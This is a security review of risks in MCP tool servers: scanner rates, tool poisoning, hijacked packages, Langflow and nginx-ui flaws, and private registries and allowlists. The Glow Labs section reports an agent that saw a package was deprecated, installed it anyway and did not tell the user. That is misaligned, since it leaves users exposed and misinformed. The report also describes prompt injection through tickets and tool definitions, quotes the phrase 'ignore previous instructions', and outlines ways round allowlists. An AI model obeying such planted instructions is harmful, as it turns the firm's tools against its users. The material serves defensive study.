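The correction lowers the rate much more for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the machine by putting them in a tool's input. The scanner flagged 152 servers for it (1.06%), but only 7 of the 42 checked findings were real, so the corrected rate is 0.18%, or about 25 servers. A reviewer has to trace what the program does with the input to confirm the flaw, which can't be done by matching text patterns.

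The corrected rates for the high-severity flaws (6.83%, 0.54% and 0.18%) add up to 7.55%, in line with Kraishan's estimate of about 7.6%. The rates can be added because few servers had more than one kind of flaw.

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the flaws that the scanner missed. Kraishan checked 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real flaws in two. The scan covered 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical, the scanner missed flaws in about 4,000 files, or more than 1,000 even at the low end of the margin of error. The true share of flawed servers could therefore be well above 7.6%. Kraishan did all the checking alone, so nobody has tested whether a second reviewer would agree.

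### Trend Micro's sweep of 19,000 repositories

*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes a four-stage search through just over 19,000 open-source repositories, using language models instead of text patterns. Both work for TrendAI, the Trend Micro business behind two of the internet scans.

1. An agent running Google's Gemini read the code and reported 17,558 possible vulnerabilities.
2. A second Gemini agent removed obvious mistakes, which left just over 15,000.
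3. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438.
4. They reviewed the 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

About 4.1% of the sampled reports were real. More than half of the 438 failed because the agent had ignored the context. For example, it sometimes reported that an attacker could use a flaw to write to a database that the server already let its users write to. Among the 93 confirmed vulnerabilities, the most common types were injected database queries, injected commands and access to files outside the permitted folder.

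Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 600 to 1,650 repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, contain an exploitable vulnerability. But they mistakenly apply the 4.1%, which is a share of reports, to the 19,000 repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 reports gives about 610 real vulnerabilities. These would affect at most 3.2% of repositories, since one repository can have several (the 93 seem to come from 68 repositories). The researchers also allow for the Claude agent having wrongly discarded up to 40% of the real vulnerabilities, which would raise the maximum to about 5%.

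Signs of AI-written code, such as emoji and long runs of error handling, appeared in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with an estimated 20% or more overall. This is weak evidence that AI-written servers are less safe, because the 20% is a deliberately low estimate and larger programs are more likely to contain both the signs and the flaws.

### Why the rates differ so much

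Trend Micro's range includes Kraishan's 7.6%, but the two studies counted almost entirely different problems. Trend Micro left out servers whose only problem was a missing login, since most tool servers lack one. Most of Kraishan's figure comes from missing or disabled protection of that kind.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a third rate, 7.2%, which is also close to Kraishan's, probably by coincidence. The abstract gives this rate alongside a total of 1,899 servers, and Kraishan repeats the two numbers together. But the researchers ran their code scanner only on the 583 servers with at least ten GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. They found vulnerabilities in 42 of the 583, and half of those 42 had exposed passwords or keys. The servers date from March 2025, when the protocol was four months old.

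Many listings don't lead to a real server. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and rejected about half as placeholders, inactive copies or projects with no working code. They kept only 26.4% of the entries from MCP Market. Counting the rejected entries as servers without flaws could cut the measured rate of flawed servers by half or more.

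Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year. This is hard to explain, because Anthropic had published the protocol less than a year before the paper appeared in September 2025. Some of these projects may be older programs that later added a tool server, or the dates may be wrong.

The highest rate comes from the security company Securin, which reports that 70% of the 1,770 repositories it scanned let attackers inject commands. Kraishan's raw rate for the same flaw was 1.06%, and most of those findings were false alarms. Different samples can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, so the two scanners must have used very different tests.

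Researchers also disagree about what an attacker can do. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) assume in *Agent Smith in Action* that the attacker can call a server's tools, for instance by steering the model. Under this assumption, a tool that runs any command counts as a flaw, even if its developer intended it to work that way. The assumption suits the 300-person firm, whose agent reads tickets that any customer can write.

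The SCAN-MCP scanner also looks for tools that are dangerous only in combination. On one server, a tool called `execute_command` blocked certain commands, such as the one that deletes files. Another tool, `write_file`, saved text to disk. An attacker could use `write_file` to save a blocked command as a script, then run it with `execute_command`.

The researchers took a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language, and tried to reproduce each of SCAN-MCP's 150 reports on an isolated machine. They confirmed 124, including 19 that needed a combination of tools. Those 19 came from nine of the 100 servers, and a reviewer could miss them by checking each tool separately.

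Zha and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same 100 servers, and the results show how much the choice of scanner matters.

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model without the extra analysis | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 0% |

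SCAN-MCP did best in a test by its own developers, but it still missed 43 real flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found. A clean result from any one scanner is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe. SCAN-MCP also produced 27,123 reports on a larger set of 10,121 servers. The researchers didn't check most of these reports and warn against using the total to measure how common flaws are.

A firm that looks servers up in a public vulnerability database will find few of these problems. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) lists 35 vulnerabilities in open-source tool servers, found by searching the US national database up to February 2026, and another 18 from reports on GitHub. Even the lower estimates from Trend Micro's data imply that hundreds of vulnerabilities had no public record.

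### How common is tool poisoning?

Tool poisoning is the best-known attack specific to tool servers, but researchers have found very little of it in published code. Kraishan's scanner found none. In *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* (2026), independent researcher Christopher Lusk reports seven flagged servers and no confirmed cases. Two of the seven were security tools that contained phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" because they search for those phrases, and another was a deliberate test.

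Padilla, by contrast, flagged 47 of the 414 live servers in the July 2026 audit, or 11.4%. The studies tested for different things.

| Source | Servers flagged | What the researcher examined | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 0 of 14,353 | Tool definitions in published code | Misses disguised wording |
| Lusk | 7 of 1,139, none confirmed | Tool definitions in published code | Misses disguised wording |
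| Hasan and colleagues | 4 of 73, "potential" | Definitions returned by servers they had installed | Small sample, early version of the scanning tool |
| Padilla | 47 of 414 | Definitions and behaviour of live remote servers | Includes changes that may be harmless |

Padilla's category covers more than hidden instructions. The testing program requested each server's tool list twice, up to 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and flagged any unannounced change. A server that reveals more tools once someone starts using it would fail this test without being malicious. Another test sent the server a fake tool definition and checked whether the text came back in a later reply. This could also happen if the server repeats its input.

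Padilla hasn't measured how often these tests raise false alarms or said how many of the 47 servers each test flagged. None of the three vulnerabilities Padilla describes in detail is a poisoned tool definition. The 47 are best read as servers that deserve a closer look.

Kraishan found no obvious poisoning and calculates from this that at most 0.027% of servers contain it. But the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. With 4,238 repositories, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.09%. Obvious poisoning would still be rare, but it could be about three times as common as Kraishan's limit allows.

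Scans of published code can't rule out poisoning that appears only when a server runs. SecurityBrief reports that the company Island found 32 servers whose code downloads and executes other code, and a scan can't show what they will download.

The risk can be high even if the rate is low, because attackers need only one poisoned server that people install. The SANDWORM_MODE malware shows that some attackers have tried this.

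### Stars, updates and other signals

Few buyers can audit a server's code, so they may judge it by its stars, recent updates or licence. Kraishan tested whether these signals predict a high-severity finding. The table shows how the odds of such a finding differ with each signal. The odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without. Every result except the one for silent drift holds the other signals in the table constant.

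| Signal | Odds of a high-severity finding |
|---|---|
| 1,000 stars instead of none | About a fifth |
| Twice as many code files | About 1.6 times |
| Twice the age | About 1.25 times |
| Archived repository | About 1.5 times |
| Code updated in the past 180 days | No reliable difference |
| A stated licence | No reliable difference |
| Silent drift between versions | 2.96 times |

Kraishan found practically no direct relationship between a server's stars and its findings. Popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more findings. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, but 7.5% of them, or about one in 13, still had at least one.

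The worst result, 18.6%, was in the second-lowest tenth by stars. Popularity can't explain why this tenth did worse than the lowest, because 7,156 servers had no stars, so both tenths must consist entirely of servers with none. This rules out Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second-lowest tenth had enough visibility to attract users but not enough to attract reviewers.

The effect of size is partly an artefact, because Kraishan's analysis used the uncorrected findings and a scanner has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer program. Together, the signals in the statistical model explained only about 5% of the variation between servers.

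Silent drift is the strongest warning sign in the table. If 6% of servers without it had a high-severity finding, for example, odds 2.96 times as high would mean that about 16% of servers with it did. But Kraishan didn't adjust this result for size or age, and large, actively developed servers may have more drift and more flaws. Kraishan instead attributes both to careless development. A buyer can see drift in the registry without reading any code, so it's a quick way to decide which servers to review first. Drift is little help in judging a server that has only one version.

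Marketplace badges don't seem to help much in identifying secure servers. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* compares security problems in 9,695 servers with information from popular directories. Verified servers had nearly as many problems on average as unverified ones, and neither popularity nor activity was a reliable sign of security.

Who maintains the server may matter more. Hasan and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in the 61 official servers, which companies maintained for their own products. At the rate found in the rest of the sample, about five would have had one. But the scanner mostly found exposed keys and missing access controls, so official servers may still have subtler mistakes.

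### Archived servers that agents install from memory

Sometimes nobody weighs these signals because a coding agent chooses the server. Zorz's November 2026 article on agents that install deprecated servers is based on research by Glow Labs, part of the security company Glow. In one session that Glow Labs documented, an agent that was asked to set up a GitHub tool server installed an old example server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. The example server's repository is archived, with a notice that it will get no more security updates.

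The researchers saw this with several host applications, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In 98% of the sessions they studied, the agent apparently took the server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often agents choose such servers overall.

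Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) explains why the same thing happens with other developer tools. An old tool may have years of tutorials and example code in the training data, while its replacement has a few months of announcements, so the model suggests the name that appeared most often in training.

Glow Labs found four high-severity vulnerabilities in the archived servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use a hidden instruction to make the agent start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The host application treats the command as part of the browsing the user has already approved. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and wouldn't fix it there. Glow Labs hasn't seen anyone exploit these flaws.

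The abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. Downloads don't measure the number of users, but five of these are among the 100 most downloaded MCP packages on npm.

Warnings may not solve the problem. The maintainers said they would consider marking the browser package as deprecated on npm, but `npx` installs deprecated packages anyway. In one session, the agent looked up a package, saw that it was deprecated, installed it and didn't tell the user.

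Ordinary security software can easily miss these servers too. A server started with `npx` doesn't appear in a project's list of dependencies or in an inventory of installed applications, and the four vulnerabilities have no entries in the public databases that scanners use. The firm would have to search employees' machines for the old package names, starting with the settings files of their AI applications.

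## What does hosting inside the perimeter remove, and what remains?

When a firm takes over a tool server that an outsider was running, it removes two risks. The outsider stops receiving the firm's data, and nobody can intercept the traffic by buying an expired domain. A few other risks get worse, but most stay the same because the program and its dependencies are the same wherever they run.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, advises organisations to run tool servers locally when possible, to choose maintained projects, and to give the code their strictest review. A firm that moves a package to its own machine without reviewing it has followed only part of that advice.

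### Nine threats compared

The effect of moving a server inside the perimeter depends on where it ran before. In the table's first comparison, the 300-person firm moves a public email package from its support workers' laptops to one shared copy in its own cloud account. In the second, it stops using a remote email server run by a stranger and runs the same code itself. Both comparisons assume the firm uses an ordinary container, installs the package in the usual way and adds no login, pins or network rules.

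| Threat | Moved off staff laptops | Taken over from an outsider | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile publisher | Reduced | Increased | A container keeps the code away from staff files, but code that ran outside now runs inside the network |
| Hijacked update | Unchanged | Unchanged | Installation still fetches whatever dependencies are current |
| Lookalike name | Unchanged | Unchanged | Somebody still chooses the package by its name |
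| Data sent to an outside operator | Doesn't apply | Removed | The firm is now the operator |
| Takeover of the server's address | Doesn't apply | Removed | The firm controls the address |
| Flawed code | Unchanged | Increased | The flaws are the same, and the firm now has to install the fixes |
| Hostile text in tool results | Unchanged | Unchanged | A customer's ticket contains the same words wherever the server runs |
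| Stolen credentials | Increased | Reduced | One machine holds all the keys, but no outside company does |
| Access without a login | Increased | Reduced | A shared server has a network address, which the firm can keep off the internet |

Moving the server inside the perimeter brings both benefits only if an outsider ran it before. If the firm's staff ran everything on laptops, the one clear improvement is that the package can no longer read their files.

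A shared server makes it less likely that a hijacked update will be installed, but exposes more workers if it is. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of 20 laptops would install a short-lived malicious release was nearly one in five. A single shared server on the same schedule has about a 1% chance, but if it installs the release, it exposes all 20 workers' email, while a compromised laptop exposes only one worker's. The average number of workers affected is unchanged, at about 0.2.

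Hosting a server internally can also add a new kind of name confusion. According to the NSA, some programs that route agents' requests look up tool names both in public registries and among local modules. If an attacker publishes a tool under the same name as an internal one, such a program might load the attacker's version instead.

The firm would change more by writing the server itself, because it would then have no outside publisher for the server and no public listing to mistake for another. But a dependency could still be hijacked, and the firm's developers could make the same mistakes that scanners find in public code.

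### What outbound rules can stop

The fake Postmark package would have leaked every email even from a container that could contact only Postmark. To prevent the leak, the firm would have needed rules for requests to Postmark too, such as a check that rejected any recipient the worker hadn't entered. Blocking Postmark altogether would have prevented the theft but also stopped the tool from working.

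Outbound rules work much better against malware that contacts its author's machine. The imitation PostgreSQL server's installation script, for instance, sent details of the computer to an outside address. A rule allowing connections only to the firm's own database would have blocked that message, but a machine needs internet access during installation to fetch packages from npm. A rule that took effect only when the server started would have been too late.

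### One machine with everybody's keys

An email tool on a support worker's laptop needs one mailbox password. A shared server that sends mail for 20 workers and also searches the ticket system holds a key for each mailbox, or one key that opens them all, so an attacker who breaks in can take everything at once.

The setup instructions for many servers make those keys easy to steal. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, examined 19,402 tool servers and found that 9,294 (48%) recommended putting keys in a `.env` file, which stores settings as plain text. The alternative was a JSON settings file, also in plain text. Either file can hold the keys to several services. TrendAI later described the 48% as covering both kinds of file. If the original wording is right, the share of servers with unsafe instructions is higher than 48%.

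These figures measure what the instructions recommend, and a careful firm can ignore the instructions. Oliveira and Fiser wrote a script that keeps the keys out of the settings file by fetching them from the operating system's password vault when the server starts. But the script then passes the keys to the server as environment variables, which a hostile package could still read.

A shared server can also expose one user's data to another. IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to information disclosure* (2026) describes such a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents. Langflow stored each tool server's connection under the name the user had given it. If two employees each named a server "email", the second employee's agent could use the first employee's connection and receive data through it.

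IBM rated this flaw 4.2 out of 10 for severity. It could occur only when the two employees shared a running process and had both turned on caching, so running Langflow on separate laptops would prevent it.

### From a tool server to the cloud account

A machine in a cloud account often has a role, which is an identity with its own permissions. An attacker may find this role more useful than the keys in the machine's files. TrendAI found command-injection flaws in two tool servers that let agents manage cloud services, `aws-mcp-server` for Amazon's cloud and `azure-mcp-server` for Microsoft's. Each of the three vulnerability reports has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. TrendAI calls both servers "non-official" but lists Microsoft as the affected vendor for one report, so it's unclear who is responsible for the Azure server.

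TrendAI describes how an attack on the Amazon version could work.

1. The attacker finds a server that accepts requests and puts a command in a tool's input.
2. The server runs the command on its virtual machine.
3. The command requests the temporary keys for the machine's role from the cloud's metadata service, an internal address that provides them to programs on the machine.
4. The attacker uses the keys to reach whatever the role can reach, such as stored files and databases.
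5. If the role allows it, the attacker creates new users or machines as a way back in.

The flaws in this scenario are real, but TrendAI doesn't describe a real attack that followed it. The damage would depend mainly on the role's permissions. If the role could only write to one log, for example, the attacker would gain little from its keys. A laptop wouldn't normally have such a role, although it might hold the worker's own cloud keys.

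A tool server can also expose internal systems to text from outside the firm. For example, if an agent that reads support tickets also has a database tool, instructions in a ticket could lead it to query the firm's internal database. The NSA warns that such text can spread further when one agent's output becomes another's input.

Attackers may also be able to use the server itself to reach internal addresses. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization*, a bulletin from August 2026, describes how a Langflow user could enter an internal address in place of a language model's address, and Langflow would send requests there. Those requests could go to the cloud's metadata service, even if the firm had turned on Langflow's protection against them.

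### An open door in nginx-ui

Developers sometimes leave out a login because a server seems harmless or private. The NSA gives the example of a weather tool that a developer deploys without restrictions and somebody later connects to sensitive data. nginx-ui, a web interface for managing the nginx web server, had a login, but it didn't cover everything.

GitLab's *nginx-ui's Unauthenticated MCP Endpoint Allows Remote Nginx Takeover* (2026) explains CVE-2026-33032. Nginx-ui had two addresses for tool requests. `/mcp` required a login and checked the caller's IP address against an allowlist, but `/mcp_message` checked only the allowlist. The allowlist was empty by default, which the software treated as permission for everyone. Anyone who could reach `/mcp_message` could therefore call every tool, including those that rewrite nginx's configuration and restart it.

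A firewall would have kept strangers on the internet away from nginx-ui, but not an intruder already on the firm's network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild* reports that such an attacker needed only one request to take full control of an nginx server.

Operators had little time to patch. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that the fix came out on 15 March 2026 and that Pluto Security, which had found the flaw, published some details the same day. The security advisory followed on 30 March. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Recorded Future, which tracks attackers, listed the flaw among those exploited during March, so a firm that waited for the advisory may have patched too late.

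Sources also disagreed about which version was safe. Pluto Security said 2.3.4 fixed the flaw, while the official vulnerability record listed versions up to 2.3.5 as affected. Rapid7 recommended 2.3.6, and CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026), a government alert from 17 April, lists all earlier versions as vulnerable. A firm that upgraded to 2.3.4 in March might have stayed exposed while its records showed the flaw as fixed.

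### Four Langflow upgrades in fifteen weeks

Langflow can offer workflows built in it as MCP tools. Between late August and early December 2026, anyone who ran it had to upgrade at least four times to get fixes for newly published flaws.

| Published in 2026 | Affected versions | What an attacker could do | Account needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August | 1.0.0 to 1.11.1 | Run flows and read files | No | 1.11.2 |
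| 28 August | 1.0.0 to 1.11.2 | Read some keys stored in public flows | No | 1.11.3 |
| 28 October | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | Run any code on the server | No | 1.13.0 |
| 3 December | 1.0.0 to 1.13.0 | Read or change data | Yes | 1.13.1 |

The October flaws were the most serious. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that two of the four scored 9.8 out of 10 and that attackers could exploit them without an account. IBM said that attackers could exploit one through "model context protocol tool enumeration", which means requesting the list of tools. Langflow 1.12.8 also signed visitors in automatically as superusers by default, without a password. The code included a warning that only development environments should use this setting.

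Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, already has a module for the login flaw. The module connects to a Langflow server without credentials and lists its tools, but it doesn't run code. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes how an attacker could then use the superuser session to create a flow containing Python code and have Langflow run it. That is plausible, but The Hacker News doesn't mention such an attack in its account of IBM's bulletin. According to The Hacker News, the bulletin also doesn't state whether turning off automatic login protects a server.

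As of 30 October, the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities included neither critical flaw, though it listed six other Langflow flaws. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks through a different flaw that let strangers run Python code, so attackers are clearly interested in this software.

Even a firm that installed every update promptly could have remained vulnerable. IBM attributes one of the August flaws and one of the October flaws to incomplete earlier fixes. Langflow's developers released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on the same day, but only 1.13.0 fixed the October flaws. On 3 December, the security company Intruder listed a flaw in 1.13.0 in its vulnerability tracker, under the entry *CVE-2026-127067* (2026).

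The October upgrade also required administrators to back up their data and, if they used automatic login, prepare the existing account for a password. Anyone who got locked out and reinstalled Langflow could permanently lose their flows. IBM offered no workaround for servers that couldn't upgrade yet.

IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* describes a flaw that let callers without an account run tools in other users' projects, even when the owners had protected those projects with OAuth. Internal hosting has a real advantage here, because only someone already inside the private network could have used flaws like this. But the firm would still have had to install every update itself.

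### The dispute over stdio

The stdio transport runs whatever command the configuration contains. OX Security considers this a design flaw in the official software kits, while Anthropic calls it expected behaviour.

OX's researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users add a tool server by entering a command and its arguments. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that any operating-system command a user entered ran on the machine hosting GPT Researcher. If the command didn't start a real tool server, the user got an error message, but only after the command had run.

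OX traced this behaviour to the official kits. It wants Anthropic to limit them to an approved list of commands, or to servers declared in a manifest. Either change would protect every application built on the updated kits. OX thinks it is unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of developers to find and handle the problem on their own.

Anthropic told OX Security that it didn't see a valid vulnerability because users can approve or deny the change to the file. That reasoning applies to a coding assistant that asks before it edits its own settings, but not to GPT Researcher, where the person entering the command may be the attacker. OX also reports that the attack required no user action in the coding tool Windsurf.

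Most accounts say that Anthropic leaves input checking to developers. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, that description came from OX, and the only word Anthropic put on record was "expected". But ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with stdio and make developers responsible for securing their code. Model Context Protocol's security policy is similar. It says that a malicious local server can already run code because somebody started it, and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

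A good technical argument for Anthropic's position is that stdio exists to start programs. Cantina, a security company, shows that the official Python kit's launch settings include a command to run. An approved list that includes `npx` would allow almost anything, since `npx` can download and run any public package. OX's own findings include the agent framework Upsonic, where attackers could get around a list of allowed commands through the arguments to `npx` and `npm`. A manifest could be stricter, but someone would still have to decide which servers to put in it.

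For an organisation that hosts its own servers, the risk depends mainly on who can set the command. Stdio gives little new power to an employee who edits the settings on a laptop, because that person can usually run programs there anyway. But an employee who can set the command on a shared server can run programs with the server's privileges and perhaps read everyone's keys. OX found a flaw of this kind in LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models. Before the developers fixed the flaw, a logged-in user could run commands by supplying a JSON configuration.

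Anthropic's reasoning therefore fits laptops better than shared servers, where OX's warning is more apt. If OX is right, a change to the official kits could remove much of the danger, and the firm should be wary of any application that uses them until it knows that outsiders can't set the command. If Anthropic is right, the firm should protect launch settings as carefully as its own code and not wait for such a change. Anthropic declined to make one, so in either case the firm has to make sure that no web form, imported file or model output can choose the command without control.

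### The case for a vendor's own server

Many of these problems arise because the firm has to run and repair software that other people wrote. If it uses the remote server run by its ticket vendor, the vendor does that work. The vendor's engineers know the product, and when they fix a flaw on their own machines, every customer gets the fix, so the firm doesn't have to find out whether 2.3.4 or 2.3.6 is the safe version.

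Some indirect evidence suggests that vendors write safer servers. Hasan and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in 61 official servers, but they scanned published code, not the services that vendors run. There's little public evidence on how quickly vendors repair their hosted servers, because outsiders can rarely see the flaws or the fixes.

That lack of visibility is the main drawback. As with any remote server, the firm can't pin the approved version or test updates before its agents use them. A vendor's mistake can also affect many customers at once, as it did at Asana.

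Vendors know their own products, but their tool servers can still be given broad permissions. According to the NSA, users of the GitHub tool server gave it blanket access to act for them, which could include both their public and private code repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private code into a public repository. Running the same server in-house with the same permissions wouldn't have prevented this.

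The case for a vendor is weaker when the data is in a database on the firm's own network, because the firm would have to give the vendor a way into that network.

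## How are a private registry and gateway set up and enforced?

A private registry lists the tool servers an organisation has approved, and a gateway controls how agents use them. An employee can still connect an agent to another server unless the organisation also sets rules in the host applications, which start or contact the servers.

Suppose the support team at the 300-person firm asks for an open-source email server that sends messages through Postmark, and the firm decides to run one shared copy in its own cloud account. The table covers the server from request to retirement.

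| Step | Threat | How the step can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what staff already run | Servers nobody approved | A network scan misses servers on laptops | Unknown names in usage logs |
| Check the publisher and source | Lookalike packages | An attacker controls the real publisher's account | A package file with no match in the repository |
| Review the code and tool definitions | Malware, flaws, tool poisoning | Harmful code waits for a later trigger | Connections to unexpected addresses |
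| Build once from a lock file with hashes | Dependencies hijacked later | The lock file already includes a bad version | A public alert about that version |
| Sign the image and store it internally | A swapped or altered program | An attacker controls the build system | A signed image with no matching build request |
| List it in the private registry | Staff searching public listings | Staff ignore the registry | Calls to unlisted servers |
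| Allow only that entry in host applications | Unapproved servers | The rules match only names, or don't load | An unapproved test server connects |
| Route calls through a gateway | Stolen keys, excessive access, changed definitions | Someone connects to the server directly | Calls in the server's log but not the gateway's |
| Monitor, update and withdraw | New flaws and hostile updates | Old sessions keep using a withdrawn server | Calls after the withdrawal date |

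The NSA recommends many of these steps in its 20 May 2026 guide. A broader 2026 guide to AI agents, backed by the cyber agencies of five countries, calls for rigorous monitoring and human oversight.

### From the request to a signed image

Some support workers may already have installed an email server themselves. The NSA recommends finding such servers by scanning the internal network regularly and comparing the results, because servers may change ports. It also advises keeping an inventory of each server's version and patch history.

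A network scan won't find stdio servers, so the firm has to look for them in settings files and usage logs. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, Claude Code can export the names of the servers and tools people use, but an administrator has to turn this on.

The firm should check the publisher by following the links from Postmark's website to the code instead of searching npm for a likely name. This would have exposed the fake `postmark-mcp`, because Postmark hadn't published its server on npm.

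The publisher check can't catch malware released through the real publisher's account. Attackers seem to have done this to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, in March 2026 by bypassing its normal build process and uploading malicious packages directly to PyPI (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). The developers then compared earlier releases with the matching commits in their code repository. A reviewer can do the same for the email server and ask about any file that appears only in the package. The malware in the cloned Oura Ring server was in such a file.

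Next, the reviewers run the server in an isolated container and save the tool definitions it returns. They also send a message through a Postmark account kept for testing. With version 1.0.16 of the fake package, the test would have revealed the extra recipient. The test wouldn't catch code that starts copying messages a month later, so someone still has to read the code.

The firm then builds a container image from a lock file with hashes. Each time the server starts, it uses that image and downloads no packages. Corelight's frozen servers kept the same packages throughout a two-week test of a similar method.

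The build system signs the finished image with a private key, and the firm stores the image in its own image store. The machines that run tool servers check the signature and refuse unsigned images. LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0 and advises users to get the public key from a fixed commit. This is safer than using a release tag because nobody can change a commit without changing its hash.

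A signature shows only that the firm's build system approved the image. An attacker who controls that system can sign malware. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack on their project began with Trivy, a security scanner used in their build process. The firm should therefore also pin and restrict the tools that check its code.

### A private registry with the official interface

The official registry has a published interface specification, which defines the requests host applications send and the format of the replies. The firm's registry can follow the same specification and return only its own entries. According to Model Context Protocol, this lets private registries work with host applications that already support the interface.

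The firm needs its own software to run a private registry, because the official registry's code isn't designed for self-hosting and its maintainers can't support organisations that try. GitHub's setup instructions use Microsoft's Azure API Center as an example.

Small differences in how clients use the registry's address can still break the connection. Copilot adds the path `/v0.1/servers` automatically, so the registry returns an error if an administrator has already included it. The coding agent Amp needs the full address, including the path, according to its *MCP Registry Allowlist*.

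The firm's entry for the email server might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "com.example/support-email",
  "description": "Sends replies from support mailboxes",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "remotes": [
    {
      "type": "streamable-http",
      "url": "https://tools.example.com/support-email/mcp"
    }
  ]
}
```

The address leads to the firm's gateway, so support workers never download the package. The entry should contain no passwords or keys. According to personal notes titled *GitHub Copilot MCP Registry*, Copilot currently needs to read the registry without logging in.

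The registry format has no field for tool definitions, so the firm keeps a separate record of the tools it has approved. There is no standard format for this. A simple version could be:

```json
{
  "server": "com.example/support-email",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "image": "sha256:4be1...07d9",
  "tools": {
    "create_draft": {
      "definition": "sha256:c720...18ab",
      "allowed": ["support"]
    },
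    "send_email": {
      "definition": "sha256:a93f...5c20",
      "allowed": ["support"]
    },
    "delete_email": {
      "definition": "sha256:61de...f944",
      "allowed": []
    }
  }
}
```

The hashes are invented and shortened here. To produce a real one, the firm would do the following:

1. Start the approved image and request its tool list.
2. Take each tool's whole definition, including the description of every input, since an attacker can hide instructions there too.
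3. Sort the fields and standardise the spacing, so that a harmless change of order doesn't alter the hash.
4. Compute the hash and store it with the names of the groups that may use the tool.

A server that puts the current date in a description would get a new hash every day, so the developers would have to remove the date or exclude it from the hash.

### Why a registry alone is only advice

A registry helps people find approved servers, but a host application may let them use others. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes two policies for Copilot. Under "Allow all", the default, developers see the firm's servers as recommendations but can use any server. Under "Registry only", Copilot blocks servers that aren't in the registry.

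Even "Registry only" is easy to get around. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* explains that Copilot checks only the server's name or ID, which users can change in a configuration file. An employee could run any package by labeling it `com.example/support-email`. GitHub's 2025 announcement also mentioned a check of remote addresses, but the current documentation describes only the name check.

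GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* now recommends a managed settings file, which users can't override. Firms can use it to set allowlists, which became generally available in August 2026. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) lists three kinds of rule, which match a remote server's address, a local server's exact command or a server's name. GitHub offers name rules for convenience and says they aren't a security control. At launch, the feature covered the Copilot app, its command-line tool and VS Code, but not Copilot in other editors.

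Claude Code has the same three kinds of rule. By default, users can connect any server. An administrator who sets an allowlist must also turn on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, or users can add servers to the list in their own settings. Claude Code has no built-in registry for users to browse. Anthropic suggests publishing the approved list on an internal wiki or distributing the servers as plugins.

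The table compares what each vendor documents.

| Host application and method | What it matches | What happens if the rules are missing or faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot and VS Code, managed settings | Address, exact command or name | They block a server whose configuration is malformed or can't be verified |
| VS Code, registry policy | Name or ID | The policy doesn't apply if the first download fails and no copy is stored |
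| Claude Code, managed settings | Address, exact command or name | Without an allowlist, users can connect any server |
| OpenAI's Codex | Name, plus command or address | Codex continues without cloud rules if the download fails and it has no valid stored copy |
| Amp, private registry | Package name for local servers | A machine that can't reach the registry blocks every server it would start |

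The rules for Codex come from OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. Codex also accepts rules from a file on the computer, which avoids the risk of a failed download. OpenAI's example rule for a local server gives a command without arguments. If Codex ignores the arguments, a rule that allows `npx` would let users run any npm package under the approved name.

Amp does the opposite when a download fails. This is safer, but a registry outage would stop staff from using their tools. Amp's own service checks remote servers, so that service must also be able to reach the registry. If the firm kept the registry on a private network, the service couldn't reach it and Amp would block the shared email server.

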